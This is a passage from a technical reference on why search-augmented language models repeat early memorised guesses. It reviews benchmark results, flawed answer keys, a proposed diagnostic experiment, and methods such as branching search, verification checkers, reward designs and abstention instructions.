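| Model | Without search (%) | With search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.3 | 11.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.9 | 60.2 |
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 63.8 |

DeepSeek-R1 often answered correctly without search results but not with them, which is the opposite of what anchoring would produce. On questions whose answers never change, its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% when it received search results. On questions about 2025, its accuracy rose from zero to 5.4%. Some of the lost answers may have become abstentions, since DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer more often than OpenAI's models did.

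Search results without the correct answer were more harmful than results that mixed correct and misleading answers. With search, DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.1% when the correct answer was missing and 12.5% when the results were mixed. OpenAI's o3 scored 30.0% and 34.7%, respectively.

The questions were hard to answer even without misleading pages. Given only the document with the right answer, GPT-4.1 scored 48.0% and DeepSeek-R1 49.2%. Five researchers with unlimited access to Google averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50 questions, and 50.4% when given five links, one of which contained the answer. A wrong answer on SealQA is therefore weak evidence that the system had kept an earlier guess.

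Newer scores depend heavily on how the agent searches. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna with four ways of reading the web, and it scored between 64.6% and 72.0% on SealQA. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with three search services, and it answered only 25 or 26 of 100 Seal-Hard questions correctly with each. Their agent averaged fewer than three searches per question and opened about one page, while Kim and colleagues allowed up to 100 turns.

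GPT-5 scored 43.2% on Seal-0 in Pham and colleagues' tests, and the leaderboard site LLM Stats lists Kimi K2.5 at 57.4%. *EvoSkill* (2026) reports that learned instructions raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 26.6% to 38.7%. One of these instructions required the agent to search thoroughly before settling on an answer, but the score doesn't show how much of the gain came from that instruction.

In Selvam and Ghosh's test, the agent answered 25 questions correctly with the Brave search service and 26 with Firecrawl, but the evidence it saw differed much more. A second model judged whether each page or excerpt the agent saw was enough to answer the question. It found sufficient evidence for 33 questions with Brave and only 19 with Firecrawl. At least seven of the correct Firecrawl answers therefore came without any single source that the judge considered sufficient. The agent may have remembered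 those answers or combined clues from several pages. If it had repeated a wrong answer from memory, the total would not have distinguished that from any other error.

### When the answer key is wrong

When Wei and colleagues checked the quality of SimpleQA, they found several kinds of faulty question. For one question, two reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. Another asked what year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was exhibited, but the car was shown in both 2014 and 2015. A system that gives the valid year that is not the reference answer gets no credit, even if it read a reliable page correctly.

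The estimate that 3% of questions have problems may be too low, because the third annotator's check could reveal only questions on which the annotators disagreed. If all three annotators found pages that repeated the same mistake, they would agree and the question would pass. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, so the annotators often relied on the same site. The rule requiring two websites offers limited protection when websites copy from each other.

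If the answer key for the Alder Bridge wrongly gave 1933, a system that found the opening report and answered 1934 would be marked wrong, while one that repeated its first guess of 1933 would be marked correct. Researchers looking for anchoring among the wrong answers would then examine the system that used the evidence and miss the one that kept its first guess. The Super Bowl question in the BBC News study seems to have had this kind of error in its answer key.

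Haas and colleagues also found questions that asked for a month and year but had a full date as the reference answer, and questions that asked for a full date but had only a month and year. They corrected these mismatches, but that doesn't establish that the date belongs to the right event. Before attributing an error to an early guess, researchers should check that the reference answer's source supports the subject, relation and value together.

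### A test for blaming the early guess

The following test is this reference's own suggestion, not a published method. It builds on the replay experiment by Pagadala and colleagues, but starts from a mistake a search system made on its own.

1. Ask the question many times without search and count the answers.
2. Ask it the same number of times with search, and save the queries, results and opened pages.
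3. Check whether the wrong final answers match the most common wrong answer from memory.
4. Repeat the search runs with the guess removed, and again with a different guess in its place. Do this once with new searches and once with the saved pages.
5. Add a passage that settles the question, and compare runs with and without the guess.

Suppose a model answering from memory says 1933 in 40 of 50 runs. With search, it gives the correct answer, 1934, in 30 runs and repeats its usual guess of 1933 in the other 20.

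That match is weak evidence because the web may contain the same mistake, or many accurate pages about the bridge's completion. Suppose that before looking at the match, we think there is a 30% chance that the guess caused a given error. If it did, the final answer will match the guess. If something else caused the error, assume that the two still match 70% of the time, because the same pages influenced the model's training and its search. The probability that the guess was responsible is then

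0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.38

The match raises the probability only from 30% to 38%. Changing the guess is much more informative.

If the model wrote "probably 1933" in its reasoning, the experimenter can delete that line and continue the run, but the model may form the same guess again without writing it. To make this less likely, the experimenter can use a fixed document collection and give the bridge an invented name in both the question and the pages. The model then has no stored information about that name, although other details could still lead it to recall the real bridge. To replace the guess, the experimenter can write "probably 1920" in the model's earlier reasoning.

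Suppose that removing the guess reduces the number of 1933 answers from 20 out of 50 to 5 out of 50. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 50) ≈ 0.08

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 14 to 46 points. An effect of this size could easily go undetected in a handful of runs, and one question isn't enough to estimate how common the effect is.

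The possible results point to different causes:

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Removing the guess makes 1933 less common with new searches, but not with the saved pages | The guess influenced the queries or the choice of pages |
| Removing it also makes 1933 less common with the saved pages | The guess influenced how the model read the evidence or chose its answer |
| Removing it makes no difference in either case | The documents, their ranking or a misreading is a more likely cause |
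| Replacing it with 1920 makes the model answer 1920 | The model follows guesses in its input, even ones that didn't come from its memory |
| Adding the decisive passage eliminates 1933 | The model could use clear evidence but had not found or opened it |
| With the decisive passage, 1933 persists only when the guess is present | The guess overrides evidence that the model can otherwise use |
| With the decisive passage, 1933 persists even without the guess | The model is misreading the passage or the question |

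The fifth result doesn't rule out the early guess as a cause, because guessing 1933 may be why the model failed to find the opening report. The runs with new searches test that possibility.

An outside researcher could run only part of this test on Google's AI Overviews. They could ask a Gemini model, with search turned off, when Bob Marley's home became a museum and count how often it answers 1987. But they couldn't remove a guess from the system that writes the overviews or replay the exact text it received. The linked pages disagreed about the year, so the cause of Google's error would remain uncertain even if the model answered 1987 every time.

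## What reduces the error, and when is an early guess useful?

A remedy helps only if it acts at the step where a system goes wrong. Agents became much more accurate when Pagadala and colleagues gave them a decisive passage, but in ordinary use nobody knows in advance which passage is decisive. The agent has to search for it, open it and use it, and different remedies act on each step.

### Starting from the question's own clues

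Keeping a guess out of the first queries can limit its influence. Ma and colleagues did this by filtering queries for answer terms. *Question's Gambit* (Bagheri, 2026) assigns the opening searches to a separate module, which splits the question into clues, turns them into complementary searches, then merges and reranks the results. The agent starts with those documents in its input. HyDE, by contrast, deliberately includes a guess in the query to gain useful vocabulary.

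On BrowseComp-Plus, this raised accuracy with GPT-5.5 from 83.1%, the score of Hsu and colleagues' agent, to 90.5%. The agent reads evidence before it writes any query of its own, which should reduce the effect of a wrong first guess. But better documents would also help an agent that hadn't made a guess, and the scores don't show how much each benefit contributed. The method suits questions with many clues. "In what year did the Alder Bridge open?" has only one, so splitting it would add little to a plain search for the opening year.

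### Telling the agent to look for opposing evidence

Xiao and Yu tested two instructions on agents whose user had suggested a wrong author. In one test, they told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. In the other, they told it to open at least one source for every candidate it had seen. The table shows each instruction's effect in percentage points, relative to runs with the same wrong suggestion but neither instruction. "Opened" is the share of runs in which the agent opened a document that contradicted the user.

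| Model | Search against the leading answer: opened | Search against the leading answer: accuracy | Open a source for each candidate: opened | Open a source for each candidate: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
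| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |

The first instruction worked better for all four models that improved, probably because the second covers only candidates the agent has already seen. Luna tended to put the user's candidate in its queries, so its results often mentioned nobody else. An agent with such results can follow the second instruction fully by opening one page that supports the wrong answer.

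For Sol, Luna and Qwen3-Next, accuracy rose about as much as the rate at which they opened opposing documents. These models had mostly failed to find or open the evidence, and they used it well once they had it. The other results show why opening more pages doesn't guarantee a better answer. An agent that opens everything in these fictional worlds finds equally many documents supporting each author, so it has to notice that only the right author has firsthand records.

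GLM-5 was already opening the opposing documents, so the instruction must have changed how it used them. It gained 30.1 points, more than the 21.2 it had lost because of the wrong suggestion, so the instruction probably did more than cancel the suggestion. GLM-5 also chose no author in about a fifth of runs, with or without the suggestion, and the instruction may have made it choose one more often.

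MiniMax M2.5 opened more opposing documents and did worse. It may have already been leaning towards the right author when it followed the instruction, in which case "evidence against the leading answer" would have meant evidence for the wrong one. Xiao and Yu didn't test this explanation, and they call these trials exploratory. They gave the instructions only to agents with a wrong suggestion, so the trials don't measure how much the same instructions would reduce accuracy when the suggestion is right.

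### Keeping several answers open

Even with an instruction, the agent follows a single line of search, where each step builds on the last. *Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, 2026) traces many failures to this pattern. Early on, the agent has several plausible directions, follows one before comparing them, and then runs searches that reinforce its choice. In successful runs, the agent replaced vague exploration with concrete candidates and changed direction when its current path was weak.

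Zhou's method, HypoSearch, builds both habits into the search:

1. The model proposes several lightweight hypotheses and treats them as hints about where to search.
2. It explores each hypothesis in a separate branch with a limited budget, so that one branch's findings don't steer another.
3. It compares the evidence from all the branches before committing to an answer.

For the bridge, one branch might start from 1933 and another from 1934. HypoSearch raised Qwen3.5-122B's score on the BC-small benchmark from 46.7 to 60.0. It also beat standard parallel search methods, and used fewer tool calls than five independent runs, on four benchmarks with three models. This comparison is more informative than the score increase alone because running any agent several times tends to help.

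The model still has to compare the branches well. It will find many accurate pages about the bridge's completion in the 1933 branch, but may find only one newspaper report in the 1934 branch. If it chooses the branch with more pages, it will wrongly answer 1933.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TreeSeeker*, also keep branches separate, but decide after every round where to spend the next searches. The agent can continue a promising branch, explore an uncertain one, or prune a weak one and return to an earlier point. A language model rates each option low (0), medium (1) or high (2) on three scales, and the agent picks the option with the highest score:

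score = value + uncertainty − risk

Value is the expected progress, uncertainty is how much the agent could learn, and risk is the chance of wasting searches on a misleading path. Suppose an agent has found the bridge's completion page. Reading more pages like it might rate 1 for value, 0 for uncertainty and 2 for risk, for a score of −1. Looking for reports of the opening ceremony, which could prove the guess wrong, might rate 1, 2 and 0, for a score of 3, so the rule favours that search.

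TreeSeeker's result on XBench-DeepSearch, one of its three benchmarks, fell by 4.3 points without the scores and by 8.3 points without the ability to branch and return. But a language model assigns the scores, and a model that has already settled on 1933 could rate the completion pages as valuable and safe.

A third design lets the agent follow one path but makes it harder to accept a conclusion too soon. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRewind*, have a language model estimate how hard each conclusion would be to undo. It gives a number from 0 to 1 for how far the conclusion narrows the alternatives, how much conflicting information it would suppress, and how much work the agent would have to redo if it were wrong. The system accepts the conclusion only if

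(narrowing + information loss + recovery cost) / 3 × (1 − t) < 0.35

where t estimates how likely later steps are to expose a contradiction. Suppose accepting 1933 after one page rates 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which average 0.8. With t at 0.5, the result is 0.40 and the system blocks the conclusion. If the agent already plans to read the newspaper report of the opening, t might be 0.8. The result is then 0.16, and the agent may accept 1933 for now because it will soon find out if it is wrong. When that happens, the system withdraws the conclusion and everything that depended on it, but keeps findings that have other support.

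Abaskohi and colleagues tested this on long research reports. With GPT-4o, the share of accepted conclusions that later evidence overturned fell from 31.7% to 13.1%. Across four models, the reports included 3.6 percentage points more of the reference findings, and each task took 14% longer. The researchers didn't check whether the language model's estimates were accurate, so the results support the whole system more than this formula.

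### Rewarding better searches

Developers can also try to change the agent's behavior through training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. Search agents often earn the reward for any correct final answer, so a lucky guess is rewarded as much as a careful search.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, add a condition about confidence. Their method, β-GRPO, looks at the probability the model gave to each token in its search queries and takes the lowest, c:

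reward = 1 if the answer is correct and c > β, and 0 otherwise

The rule is based on the idea that hesitant queries tend to come from runs that end badly. In most of the comparisons, runs with more confident queries were more accurate. The rule sets β to 0.4 and requires only a correct answer from a run with no search.

A 3-billion-parameter search agent averaged 30.9% exact matches on seven question sets after further training with the ordinary reward, and 34.4% after further training with β-GRPO. Among steps where the agent didn't search, the share containing a mistake fell from 42.0% to 34.7%. The share of searches that were unnecessary fell only slightly, from 21.1% to 19.9%. When asked which country the football club Sul América is in, the agent with ordinary training reasoned from memory that it was probably Brazil and never gave a definite answer. The β-GRPO agent searched and answered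 Brazil.

This reward doesn't directly discourage anchoring, because its threshold filters out only tentative guesses. The query "Alder Bridge 1933" fails if the model gives the token "1933" a probability of 0.3, but passes if that probability is close to 1. Only the requirement for a correct answer penalises a settled guess that is wrong.

*MARCH* (2026) describes a training method that rewards agreement with the documents instead. One agent, the Solver, answers a question from retrieved documents. A second extracts the claims in that answer. A third, the Checker, works out the same points from the documents without seeing what the Solver wrote. Any mismatch penalises the whole attempt. If the Solver read a page about both dates and answered 1933, the Checker might return 1934, and the Solver would be penalised even though 1933 appears on the page. The method can't correct a bad search,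 though. If the documents mention only the completion, both agents may agree on 1933.

### Checking an answer without seeing it

The idea of hiding the draft from the checker is older than *MARCH*. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) mentions Chain-of-Verification, a 2023 method in which a model writes verification questions and uses them to revise its draft. The check is most useful if the model answers those questions without seeing the draft. If it can see "1933" while answering "When did the bridge open?", it can repeat that date without checking it.

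Hiding the conversation that produced a draft may help much less than hiding the draft itself. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and asked models to find them. When the model that had written a piece reviewed it in the same conversation, its F1 score was 27.1%. In a fresh session, where it saw the piece but not the conversation, it scored 28.6%. The difference was not statistically significant.

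Song's reviewers always saw the text they were checking, so this result isn't evidence against a checker like the one in *MARCH*, which never sees the answer. It suggests that pasting "The bridge opened in 1933. Is this correct?" into a new conversation is a weak safeguard.

A different model may help more. Two fresh-session reviews by the original model found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its independence. Different models also share mistakes. Song cites a comparison of hundreds of models that found that, on one leaderboard, two models gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. If many models associate the Alder Bridge with 1933, asking a second model to answer from memory does little to check the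 first.

### Requiring a sentence that states the relation

A checker can be independent and still accept a page about the wrong event. For wrong-relation errors, a system could require a quoted sentence that states the subject, the relation in the question and the value. For the bridge, the check might work as follows:

1. Before searching, the system writes down the fact it needs and leaves the value blank: (Alder Bridge, opened in, ?).
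2. After reading, it copies a sentence from a page, and a program confirms that the page contains exactly those words.
3. A second model receives the question and the sentence, but not the proposed answer. It fills in the blank or replies that the sentence doesn't give the value.
4. The system answers only if the two values match. Otherwise, it searches again or abstains.

The checker should be able to fill the blank from "The Alder Bridge opened in May 1934" but not from "Builders completed the Alder Bridge in 1933." The second step catches invented quotations, and the third prevents the checker from reading the proposed year into a sentence about something else.

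The check would reject some good evidence. A page might describe the bridge's completion in 1933 and continue, "It opened to traffic the following May." That sentence doesn't name the bridge or the year. Including the previous sentence would solve the problem, but would also put 1933 back in the checker's input. The check could also reject evidence that the claim paraphrases. *SEVA* (2026), which presents a model for checking claims against sources, reports that the model too often labels claims as unsupported and warns that this bias could most affect claims that paraphrase their source.

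Giordano and Razniewski made the closest measurement, but they didn't test their check on values taken from another relation of the same subject. The quoted-sentence check is therefore a proposal, and its success rate hasn't been established.

Whether such a check would be worth using depends on how many errors it catches and how many correct answers it blocks. Suppose a system gives 80 correct answers and 20 wrong-relation errors. If a check stops 15 of the errors and 8 of the correct answers, 72 of the remaining 77 answers (94%) are right. Under Wei and colleagues' rule, which gives one point for each correct answer and subtracts p points for each wrong one, the check improves the total when 15p is more than 8, meaning the penalty is more than about half a point.

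### The cost of always searching

If memory produces wrong first answers, a model could search every time. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of doing so by testing nine models on 1,188 questions, with and without a search tool. About half the questions were unanswerable because they concerned the unknown future, rested on a false premise or left out necessary details.

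Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. With search, models rightly abstained on 47.7% of the unanswerable questions, down from 54.7% without it. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost only about 2.5 points on average, so for most models the harm was much smaller than the benefit.

Models did worst on questions that leave out details, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. With search, they correctly declined to answer only 22.0% of these. "When was the Alder Bridge built?" is similarly ambiguous. A search will find a page that supports one reading, and the agent may never mention the other.

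When every document retrieved for an unanswerable question indicated that it had no answer, models abstained about 90% of the time or more. They abstained less than 20% of the time when every document seemed to support an answer. Documents indicating that a question has no answer are rare because people seldom write about what nobody knows.

Searching also takes time and money. Xie and colleagues counted the tokens a model wrote, added a quarter of the tokens it read and 500 for each search, and divided the total by the number of correct responses. Search doubled this figure, from 382 to 765. For OpenAI's o4-mini, accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving at around seven searches, while abstention kept getting worse.

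A simple instruction recovered much of the loss. Telling six models that abstaining was acceptable raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. Adding examples of good abstentions raised correct abstention to 63.4%, with a 1.8-point drop in accuracy on answerable questions.

Skipping searches safely is harder, because models often misjudge when they need one. Wu and colleagues examined two agents trained to search, R1-Searcher and Search-R1. R1-Searcher could have answered correctly from memory in 20.2% of the steps where it searched, and Search-R1 in 27.7%. In the steps where they didn't search, R1-Searcher was wrong 63% of the time and Search-R1 34%.

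### When a guess helps

A good guess gives a search somewhere to start. In Xiao and Yu's trials, a correct suggestion from the user significantly improved accuracy for seven of the nine models they could compare. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a correct suggestion added 30.5 points and a wrong one subtracted 43.5. If q is the chance that the suggestion is right, it helps Luna on average when

30.5q > 43.5(1 − q)

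which requires q to be above 0.59. Claude Opus 5 lost no detectable accuracy from wrong suggestions, so even an unreliable hint would have cost it little. The value of a guess depends on the agent that receives it as well as on the guess. These suggestions came from a user, however, so the calculation may not apply to a model's own guess.

Abaskohi and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they varied the starting belief of a GPT-4o research agent. On one benchmark, the agent recovered 16.2% of reference findings with its usual starting belief, 17.5% with the most plausible of five alternatives, and 12.9% with the least plausible. If it always started from one of those two alternatives, it would need the most plausible one about 72% of the time to match its usual result. With DeepRewind, the gain was 0.9 points and the loss 1.7, which lowered that requirement to about 65%. These percentages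 are rough because the differences are small, but they suggest that an agent can guess more freely if it can undo its mistakes.

An early guess can save searches even when it is usually wrong. Suppose that checking a guess takes two searches and finding the answer from scratch takes ten. An agent that guesses correctly 40% of the time needs an average of 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 8 searches, two fewer than without guessing. In this example, guessing saves searches whenever it is right more than 20% of the time. This holds only if the check exposes wrong guesses, and a search for "Alder Bridge 1933" often wouldn't expose one.

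Mehta and Datta advise against routinely telling agents to commit to a strategy, because the instruction can reinforce a wrong interpretation. They suggest that a question may need more samples or more evidence if repeated runs on it remain unstable. But stable runs don't justify skipping the search, because a model can be consistently wrong.
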